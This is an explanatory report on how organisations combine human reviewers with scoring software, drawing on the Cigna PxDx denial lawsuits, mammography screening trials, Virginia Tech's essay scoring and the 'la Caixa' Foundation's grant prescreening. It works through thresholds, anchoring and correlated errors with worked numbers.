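The recruiters in the interviews chose how much to check, but lawsuits against Cigna, an American health insurer, allege a process in which doctors could hardly check at all. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

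At 1.2 seconds per claim, all 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours. Spending even one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed. ProPublica and the patients' lawyers concluded that doctors must have been confirming denials in bulk.

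If the doctors approved the denials without opening the files, this was not automation bias, because they had no other information to ignore. Their signatures show that they approved the denials but add no evidence that the denials were right.

Cigna rejects this account. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company calls PxDx a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It says the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembles reviews that the government's health programmes have used for years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that Cigna has also argued in court that the patients' complaint contains no facts showing an unlawful scheme.

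The same article quotes the complaint's allegation that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denied claim. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals. An insurer that judged its reviews by the number of appeals would therefore learn little about how many denials were wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed parts of the case but let others go ahead. Courthouse News reports that the surviving claims included claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members, since its own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge also accepted that three of the patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had no standing to claim that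 PxDx had denied their treatment.

Another patient left the case in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that removed him did not affect the claims of the other two named patients, so the case continued despite the "order of dismissal" in the court's list of filings the next day. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026) in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The allegations about how the doctors worked remain unproven.

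### Which remedies work?

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the score. According to Conti and colleagues, radiologists in the MASAI trial did something similar by reading each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. But the trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so we can't tell from its results how much the reading order contributed.

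Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing a score can still defer to the score afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, they said the AI had pointed out something they had missed about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI. Noticing a missed detail is a good reason to change a decision, but trust is a good reason only if the AI deserves it. An employer that records recruiters' verdicts before and after they see the score can at least see how often it changes their minds, and ask why.

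Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. One of the studies found that explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult. The effect may vary because, under Dell'Acqua's model, an explanation should help when it reduces the effort of checking. A recruiter who sees "no nursing licence found" knows what to look for in the file, but if she sees only "weak overall match" she has to read the whole file.

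A warning alone may not stop reviewers from following a wrong score. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A general warning lowers trust in every suggestion equally and doesn't help reviewers find the wrong ones.

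The best-known figure for training comes from the Washington experiment, in which some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, in this case race and social status. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training. The University of Washington announced that bias dropped by 13% among those who took the test first.

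The paper supports a narrower claim, that taking the test first reduced the tendency to favour white candidates more for well-paid jobs than for badly paid ones. Preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7% in well-paid jobs, while preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6% in badly paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The researchers also report no significant change in how strongly the recommendations influenced people. The test may therefore have led participants to make less stereotyped choices without making them more likely to resist the software.

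Employers can also give reviewers a reason to check scores by planting errors. In the example from Dell'Acqua's model, the reviewer stops checking when the software is wrong in 5% of cases, because she finds checking worth the effort only when the chance of error is above 10%. If her employer adds six cases with deliberately wrong scores to every 100 real ones, the share of wrong scores rises to 11 in 106, or 10.4%, and checking becomes worthwhile again. This works only if she knows about the planted cases and her mistakes on them count. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong and the radiologists still accepted many of those 12, but they thought they were using a genuine product.

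None of these experiments tested whether planting errors makes reviewers more accurate, so that effect is a prediction. Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose an employer adds 50 fictitious applicants to a recruiter's queue, all plainly qualified but with low scores, and she advances 20. Her estimated catch rate for such errors is 40%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The employer also needs to plant unqualified applicants with low scores, because a recruiter who advanced everyone would catch all 50 errors.

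## Which cases should a person review?

An employer that has measured how often its recruiters catch a wrong score can work out which files are worth sending to them. The usual method is a two-threshold rule, in which software rejects every file below a lower score, passes every file above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. This saves money and gives reviewers more time for each file.

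### Where the thresholds belong

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set the thresholds for software that gives each case a calibrated probability *p* of being positive, such as an applicant's chance of being qualified. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the best single cut-off is 0.5, and the software's chance of being wrong is

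min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

which means whichever of the two is smaller. The software errs on 3% of cases with a *p* of 0.03 and on 45% of cases with a *p* of 0.45. Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, who would remove this risk entirely. An organisation that can afford 100 reviews should therefore spend them on the 100 cases closest to 0.5.

No reviewer is perfect, and reviews cost money. Suppose the reviewer errs in 8% of cases, and one review costs as much as 2% of an error. Sending a case to her then costs 0.08 + 0.02, or 0.10 of an error, so it pays only when

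min(*p*, 1 − *p*) > 0.10

The reviewer should see only cases with *p* between 0.10 and 0.90. At 0.30, review cuts the expected loss, measured in errors, from 0.30 to 0.10. At 0.03, it raises the loss from 0.03 to 0.10, because she would reverse more correct rejections than wrong ones. A less accurate reviewer should see fewer cases. If she errs 30% of the time, the range narrows to 0.32–0.68, and if she errs 48% of the time, no case is worth sending to her.

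Unequal costs move the band. Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the best single cut-off at 0.10. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly rejects 8% of positive cases and wrongly passes 8% of negative ones. Counted in false alarms, the average cost of a case is

- 9*p* if the software rejects it
- 1 − *p* if the software passes it
- 0.08 × (9*p* + 1 − *p*) + 0.02, or 0.10 + 0.64*p*, if a person reviews it.

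Review has the lowest expected loss of the three options when *p* is between 0.012 and 0.55. A person should now review a case with a 5% chance of being positive, but a case with a 60% chance should go through without review because the reviewer might wrongly reject it.

Muric and Minton describe a similar shift for organisations that judge their software by F1, a common measure of accuracy that ignores correct rejections. The best single cut-off is then half the F1 the software achieves. With an F1 of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.3, and the cases most worth reviewing no longer centre on 0.5.

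The work the rule saves depends on the score. Muric and Minton's software estimates whether two records refer to the same thing, and most pairs get a probability near 0 or 1, so few need review. The score in the running example has a validity of 0.5 and leaves much more uncertainty. About 700 of the 1,000 applicants have a *p* between 0.10 and 0.90, and practically nobody is above 0.90. With the 8% reviewer and equal costs, the software could reject about 300 applicants without review but could not pass anyone.

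### Reviewing when places are limited

An employer with a fixed number of places should look for its uncertain cases among the applicants ranked near the last available place. In the running example, the 200th applicant has a 31% chance of being qualified, so the close decisions are around 31% rather than 50%.

Suppose a recruiter has time to read 100 files. She could read those ranked 151st to 250th, on either side of the cut-off, or those ranked 451st to 550th, whose scores are about average. The employer passes everyone she approves, in place of the lowest scorers who would otherwise have passed. If she approves too few people to fill the places, the employer fills the rest by score. The table shows the change in the number of qualified applicants who pass, compared with 88 when the employer uses the score alone.

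| Share of files she misjudges | Reads ranks 151–250 | Reads ranks 451–550 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +15 | +11 |
| 20% | +10 | +4 |
| 40% | +3 | −4 |

Even a recruiter with poor judgment helps near the cut-off. The applicants there have almost the same chance of being qualified, so she loses little by ignoring their scores. Further below the cut-off, each person she approves replaces someone with nearly twice the chance of being qualified, so she needs to be right more often to make up for it. The calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to errors in the score. If she relies on the same facts as the software, she will gain less than the table suggests.

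### Confident mistakes

Under a two-threshold rule, people review only the cases that score between the thresholds, so they don't see the mistakes the software makes outside that range. Even if the software is well calibrated, 50 of every 1,000 cases it rejects at a *p* of 0.05 are positive, and nobody reviews them.

Wrong inputs are worse because they can move a case far from the band. If the software misreads an applicant's honours grade, it may display a *p* of 0.04 when it should be 0.40. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could catch such mistakes because they handled every call.

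An organisation can look for confident mistakes by having someone read a random sample of the automatic decisions. If 1% of its rejections are wrong, a random sample of 300 rejections has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. This will correct the decisions of only a few applicants, but it may reveal a fault that affects thousands.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists say software has a reject option when it can decline to decide a case. The name is confusing in hiring, where rejecting an applicant is a decision. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for using this option in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise printed characters.

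Chow's rule depends only on how uncertain the software's prediction is. Learning to defer, which Muric and Minton trace to work by Mozannar and Sontag, also depends on how well a person would judge the case. Suppose the software gives two applicants a *p* of 0.30. If it rejected all such applicants, it would be wrong about 30% of them. The first applicant has an unusual career of a kind that recruiters misjudge 10% of the time, and the second has a conventional CV of a kind that they misjudge 40% of the time. The software should therefore send the first applicant to a recruiter and reject the second itself.

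This method can also catch some high-confidence mistakes. If recruiters are very good at judging foreign qualifications, the software can learn to send them those files even when its confidence is fairly high. It still can't flag a misread grade if nothing in the data marks the file as unusual.

Overall accuracy figures are not enough to set up such a system. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a proof that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of person and machine generally can't outperform both. An employer that knows its recruiters are right 75% of the time and its software 80% still doesn't know which files each should handle. It needs past cases with the software's prediction, the recruiter's verdict and the true outcome, but most employers never learn the outcome for people they rejected.

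### An experiment with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) has this kind of data because it used a task with known answers. The researchers paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer and a chance at a larger prize. Participants also saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates beforehand.

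People judged 73.5% of the statements correctly. The AI alone would have judged 73.3% correctly, but the two differed greatly in which statements they judged well. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone could have done no better than a coin toss. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had copied it.

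The best thresholds were therefore 0.33 and 0.69. If people had erred equally often on every statement, the participants' average error rate of 26.5% would have put the thresholds at about 0.27 and 0.73. The best band was narrower because statements that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. An organisation that sets its band from its reviewers' average accuracy may send them too many cases.

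Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 67.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI if it is confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.8% |
| AI if it is confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% |

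They then tested five arrangements on new participants, including every one in the table except AI alone. Each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

Selective review was the best arrangement, but it beat the AI alone by only 1.8 points, and this comparison doesn't include the time participants spent, about 47 seconds per statement. Participants did badly on the cases where the AI was confident, partly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 0.5.

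For the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference. An employer worried about anchoring can therefore hide the score from recruiters who review the uncertain files and get an independent reading with little loss of accuracy. If recruiters decide every case, hiding the score may reduce accuracy substantially, as the gap between 67.3% and 73.5% suggests.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why showing reviewers a score can make them less accurate. A recruiter may see ten years of experience on a CV, then a high score based on the same ten years, and count the evidence twice. In the model, when a weak AI's information partly overlaps with the reviewer's, its advice can reduce her accuracy, and the organisation should withhold it. Advice from a strong enough AI is still worth showing. If the overlap is small,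 even a reviewer who doesn't account for it benefits from the advice.

A better model reduces the value of human review on a task like this. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy sent people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and was barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. But the participants were members of the public checking facts that a model may have memorised. A recruiter who can telephone a former employer can get information that a better model won't have.

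### A simulation of literature screening

Researchers who review medical evidence may screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few relevant studies, and they rarely reconsider a study missed at this stage. In *A Tale of Two Thresholds* (2026), Nowak, Opalek and colleagues at the company Evidence Prime simulated a procedure in which one person screens with the help of software. The software could include a study, exclude it or postpone the decision. The team set the software's thresholds on 60 reviews published by the organisation Cochrane and tested them on another 100.

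| Simulated conditions | Relevant studies found | Records postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic human errors | at least 95% | 2–3% |
| Software trained on random labels | 97.5% | 12.6% |
| Person tends to make the same mistakes as the software | under 90% | few |

The procedure still worked well when the software was useless, because it left more records for people to screen by hand. When the simulated person made more mistakes on borderline records, the procedure found slightly fewer relevant studies, but conflicting decisions became more common, which was a warning sign.

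No such warning appeared when the person's decisions closely followed the software's. Conflicts and postponements both stayed rare, even though the procedure missed more than a tenth of the relevant studies. An employer could easily mistake this pattern for success, since its recruiters would agree with the software and few files would need a second look. The simulation used an older kind of model and made-up human errors, so the percentages may not carry over to real screening teams.

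### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real cases. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those that the software scored 10.

Breast cancer is so rare that the highest scores are the uncertain ones, so giving them the most attention is consistent with a rule that sends people the cases in the middle. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, scored 117,709 past examinations from Norway with the same brand of software. The table combines their figures for the older of two versions with the earlier assumption that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.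 Cancers include those that doctors diagnosed within two years of a normal result.

| Score | Share of examinations | Chance of cancer | Cost of the better automatic decision, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 68% | 0.12% | 0.06 |
| 8–9 | 22% | 0.44% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.1% | 0.94 |

The better automatic decision for women with a score of 10 is to recall them all, although about 94% of them are healthy. Human review is far more valuable at this score than at any other.

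Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the trial's final results, apart from the detection rates, which come from an earlier analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
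| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, close to the 45% expected from the design. If 90% of examinations need one reading and 10% need two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2.

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cases, though some are new tumours that no reader could have seen. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore met that standard, but the decrease could be due to chance.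 Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity in the AI group is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the other 1.2 would presumably have been found at a later screening or after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers the radiologists found.

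MASAI also can't show whether radiologists found the extra cancers because of the sorting or because the software marked suspicious areas on the images. A third group, in which two radiologists read the images with the marks, would have helped separate the two effects.

The trial compared AI-supported reading with double reading, not with a hard cut-off. It shows that screening programmes can use a score to decide which examinations need a second radiologist, with no loss on the outcomes it measured. Because no group left low-scoring examinations unread, the trial does not show how many cancers radiologists found despite a misleadingly low score.

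### Two German studies

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, came closer to a two-threshold rule. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, and left the rest unclassified. Two radiologists still read every examination. If one of them, after an independent reading, judged a flagged examination to be unsuspicious, an alert asked for a second look.

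Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. The alerts thus led radiologists to correct mistakes they had been confident about, which no rule based on the software's own uncertainty would have identified.

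PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Their result held up in several checks, but it depends on that correction. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, made up 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000.

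Another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, covered 15,356 women and kept both radiologists alongside the software. An examination went to a conference of radiologists if either radiologist flagged it or the software scored it 10. The conference then decided whether to recall the woman.

| | Two radiologists | With software added |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations sent to the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 |
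| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The added reader found ten more cancers, as expected when one flag is enough, but it also led to 139 more false alarms and 861 more cases for the conference. All nine invasive cancers that only the software caught were of a relatively slow-growing type. The software also scored 13 of the 115 cancers below 10, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and only the radiologists caught them.

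*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark, by contrast, cut reading by a third with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found that AI raised detection by 22%. Three trials with stronger designs showed an average rise of 13%, but the margin of error included a fall. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that bias in the non-randomised studies would produce this difference, although MASAI alone showed a rise of 29%. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort examinations, but not to replace radiologists.

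### Which cancers would nobody read?

Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, calculated the effect of a hard cut-off on examinations that two radiologists had read and software had later scored. If examinations with scores of 1 to 5 had been left unread, radiologists would have had 54% fewer examinations to read in the sample and would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found. Among the 305 women with interval cancers, 74 also had scores of 1 to 5. Leaving their mammograms unread would have changed little for these women, since two radiologists had already read them without detecting the cancer, but it would have ruled out finding those cancers through better reading.

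That sample contained far more cancers than normal screening does. Larsen and colleagues' larger set has a realistic proportion of cancers and allows comparison of several cut-offs and of two versions of the software. The table shows how many of the 737 cancers found by radiologists would have gone unread.

| Scores left unread | Share of examinations | Cancers unread, version 1.7 | Cancers unread, version 2.1 |
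|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | about half | 17 | 4 |
| 1–7 | about two-thirds | 32 | 10 |
| 1–9 | about nine-tenths | 95 | 48 |

The bottom row is the hard cut-off, which MASAI did not test. With version 1.7, the version MASAI used, this rule would have lost 95 cancers, or 13%. It might also have gained some, because 90 of the 200 interval cancers in the Norwegian data had a score of 10, and a radiologist alerted by the score might have caught a few of them. But even catching all 90 would not have made up for the loss.

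With a low cut-off, radiologists would miss far fewer cancers. Using version 2.1, they could have skipped about half of the examinations while missing four of the 737 cancers.

A cut-off that is safe with one version of the software may not be safe with the next. The update raised 58 of the 737 cancers to a score of 10 but lowered 11 others below 10, including three that both radiologists had found suspicious. A clinic that changed versions without checking its cut-offs would change which women got a second reader, perhaps without noticing.

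PRAIM provides a similar calculation for Germany. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled women from 1,905 of these examinations and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

Finding each of those 20 cancers took roughly 170 hours of reading, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and each examination was read twice. They also recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer found. If missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the programme would do better to leave these examinations unread, even if radiologists' time were free. At more than 94 times as bad, reading them may be worthwhile, depending on the cost of that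 time.

The count of 20 may also be too low. Radiologists who worked without the AI found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal without their knowledge, nearly twice the rate found by radiologists who saw the tag. The numbers are small, and the gap could exist because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Another possible explanation is that radiologists deferred to the tag, though those who saw it recalled a slightly higher share of these women.

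## How can several stages of review be arranged?

Once an organisation knows which cases people should review, it has to decide how many people look at each one, in what order, and whose verdict counts when they disagree. The same reviewers can produce very different errors depending on these choices.

### Successive stages and parallel readers

Suppose a hiring process has three successive stages, and each passes 90% of the qualified applicants who reach it. Together they keep

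0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

so the process loses more than a quarter of the qualified applicants, although no single stage looks harsh.

Suppose two readers assess the same file and either can pass it. If each misses 10% of qualified applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. However, more unqualified applicants also pass. If each reader wrongly passes 5% of unqualified applicants, together they pass 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

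The table applies these error rates to the 200 qualified and 800 unqualified applicants in the running example. Real recruiters are much less accurate than this, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Rule | Qualified applicants who go on | Unqualified applicants who go on | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 180 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Either of two readers can pass a file | 198 | 78 | 1,780 |
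| Both readers must pass it | 162 | 2 | 1,220 |
| All three readers must pass it | 146 | 0 | 1,384 |

The figures in the last column are for readers who work one after another and skip files an earlier reader has settled. Two readers who work at the same time finish sooner but read 2,000 files between them. Under the rule that lets either reader pass a file, 276 people go through, so an employer with 200 places would still have to choose among them.

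### Why the order of reading matters

The 1% figure holds only if the readers' mistakes are unrelated. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses a file the first missed

If the second reader copies the first, the last term is 1 and the pair misses 10%, the same as one reader.

Readers who don't see each other's verdicts can still make the same mistakes, because some files are hard for everyone. Suppose each of two readers misses 2.5% of the qualified applicants with conventional careers, who make up four-fifths of the total, and 40% of those with unusual ones. Each reader misses 10% overall, and 3.25% are missed by both, more than three times the 1% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

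Showing a reviewer the score first makes her and the software more likely to miss the same applicants, and this can happen even as she becomes more accurate overall. Suppose the software misses 10% of qualified applicants, and a recruiter working alone also misses 10%, whether or not the software got them right. Once she sees the scores, she misses only 2% of the applicants the software got right but 60% of those it got wrong. Her overall miss rate falls from 10% to 7.8%. But the share of qualified applicants that both miss rises from 1% to 6%, because she now catches only 40% of those the software missed, down from 90%.

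An employer that wants a second opinion should collect the reviewer's verdict before revealing the score. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial in which a funder ran its usual human review of grant applications and revealed the AI's output afterwards.

### Virginia Tech's admissions essays

Testing companies have long had one person and one machine mark each essay in exams such as the GRE, and they add a second person when the two scores are far apart. Virginia Tech, a US public university, adopted a similar arrangement for its admissions essays in 2025. Applicants write four short essays. The university trained its model on past essays and the scoring rubric, according to Fortune (2025).

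| | Until 2025 | From autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each essay's first two readers | two people | one person and a language model |
| Gap that brings in another person, on a 12-point scale | more than 4 points | more than 2 points |

Virginia Tech (2025) presented the narrower gap as a way to ensure accuracy. It certainly triggers more reviews. If each reader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and are unrelated to the other reader's, two readers will differ by more than four points on about 6% of essays and by more than two points on about 35%.

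But a gap reveals only errors that the readers don't share. Each score can be written as

score = true quality + shared error + own error

When the university subtracts one score from the other, any error they share cancels out. If the model learned from past readers to mark down a certain style, and the current reader also dislikes it, the two scores will agree and nobody will look again.

The university said that its researchers had tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement gave no agreement rate. Even a high rate could be misleading, because if human marks average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, software that gave every essay a 7 would come within two points of the human mark 68% of the time. A useful report would compare the model's agreement rate with the rate from giving every essay the same mark, and with the rate at which two human markers agree.

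Small differences can also add up. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model's role as confirming the human score, which suggests that the human score stands when the gap is small. If the university adds the marks together, a reader who marked all four of an applicant's essays two points too low would reduce her total by eight points out of 48. Even an accurate model would not trigger a review, because the gap on each essay would be too small.

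The new system would save a lot of time. The university received 57,622 applications for autumn 2025, and a person takes about two minutes per essay, according to the admissions consultancy Top Tier Admissions. Reading every essay once would take people about 7,700 hours. With the error rates assumed above, the old system would need about 15,800 hours and the new one about 10,400. If the model and the human reader differed by more than two points on only 10% of essays, the new system would need about 8,500 hours.

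Briefly's *AI may be scoring your college essay* reports that essays with a large gap have to wait for another reader, but the university still expected to send decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual.

### Who should resolve a large gap?

An extra review is wasted if it can't change the outcome. In its 2026 competition for healthcare research, the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, adds a fourth reviewer when scores for a proposal differ widely, but only if the proposal could still reach the shortlist.

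Asking the original reviewers to settle their differences is cheaper but may not work. The Croatian Science Foundation does this when reviewers' average scores are far apart. In September 2026 its complaints committee found that many reviewers had kept their original scores, and that the averages sometimes still differed by six points or more. Srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reports that the committee said the foundation should have sought an additional review in such cases.

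The committee also noticed applications with marks such as 5, 5 and 2 on a single criterion, where one reviewer's low mark had effectively ruled out the project. A rule based on average scores can miss such a disagreement if the reviewers agree on the other criteria, so the committee wanted formal rules for gaps on single criteria too.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's proposed rejections

If the main worry is missed cases, an organisation can save reviewers' time by having them check only the cases that the software would reject. The "la Caixa" Foundation does this in its yearly competition for biomedical grants of up to €1 million. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for the foundation and its contractors, describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

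Three language models, trained on proposals and peer-review scores from earlier years, assess the scientific text of each proposal without personal details about the applicants. The software flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class, which in 2023 meant a score below 5.54 out of 8. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then check each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal joins the unflagged ones in full peer review.

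The system therefore rejects a proposal only if all five voters reject it. If each voter wrongly rejected 10% of good proposals and their mistakes were unrelated, the system would reject one good proposal in 100,000.

The table shows the published results. The figures for flagged and rescued proposals in 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarises an article in Nature. The 2026 results come from the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026), which gives only the final number of rejections.

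| Year | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by a reviewer | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | – | – | 78 |

The 2022 trial is the most informative because it rejected nobody. The foundation ran the new system alongside its usual process and found that one of the 86 proposals the system would have rejected had won a grant. The competition funds roughly 25 to 33 projects a year, according to the handbook *Funding by Algorithm*. Rejecting 86 proposals at random would therefore have eliminated four or five winners. The system did better, but one missed winner in 86 rejections is still a far higher rate than one in 100,000.

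The five votes were not independent, because the models learned from the same past decisions and the human reviewers had helped make such decisions. The foundation chose these reviewers partly because they knew what kind of project usually wins. The missed proposal was unlike the usual winners, and the experts who reviewed it in full disagreed about it.

The reviewers also received 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and they knew the pile included some unflagged ones. They rejected one that later won a grant. It too was an unusual project, so reviewers can make this kind of mistake even when the software hasn't flagged a proposal.

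Reviewers rescued 65 flagged proposals in 2022 and 2023, but none of them won a grant and only one reached the interviews. If the rescued proposals had been as good as the average entry, about four would have won. These figures give little support to the view of Carbonell Cortés and colleagues that the results show how important reviewers are for rescuing wrongly flagged proposals. The numbers are small, and a project that misses out on a grant may still be a good one. But on this evidence, the models were mostly right to flag the proposals that were rescued, and the reviewers missed the one flagged proposal that deserved rescuing.

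The reviewers' checks also reduce the time that the system saves. In 2025, two people checked each of the 122 flagged proposals, for a total of 244 short checks. Each of the 76 rejections saved at least three full reviews, or at least 228 in total. If a short check takes a fifth as long as a full review, the net saving is about 179 reviews, or 8% of the 2,142 that the foundation would otherwise have needed. Many of the reviewers in the trial doubted that this was worthwhile for a programme of this size, and some proposed a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation answered that about 30% of the proposals sent to peer review were still immature, so a lottery might fund weak projects.

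The delay is modest. For the competition that opened in September 2026, the "la Caixa" Foundation (2026) scheduled its eligibility checks for November and December and full peer review for January to April. A wrong rejection has longer consequences, because the person who led the rejected proposal can't lead another in the following year's competition. (The same ban applies to people whose proposals get a low score in peer review.)

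### Letting some rejected cases through

Since 2023 the foundation has rejected the proposals that fail these checks, so it no longer learns which of them would have won. The models could also reinforce their own mistakes, because Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions to learn from earlier rejections as examples of weak proposals, even though those proposals have no peer-review score. If the system wrongly rejects an unusual project one year, it could become more likely to reject a similar one the next.

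An organisation can check whether its software is wrongly rejecting cases by picking some rejected cases at random and passing them to the next stage for full assessment. Having someone reread a sample of rejections takes less work, but the rereader may make the same mistakes as the software. A full assessment gives better evidence, provided the assessors don't know which cases were picked at random.

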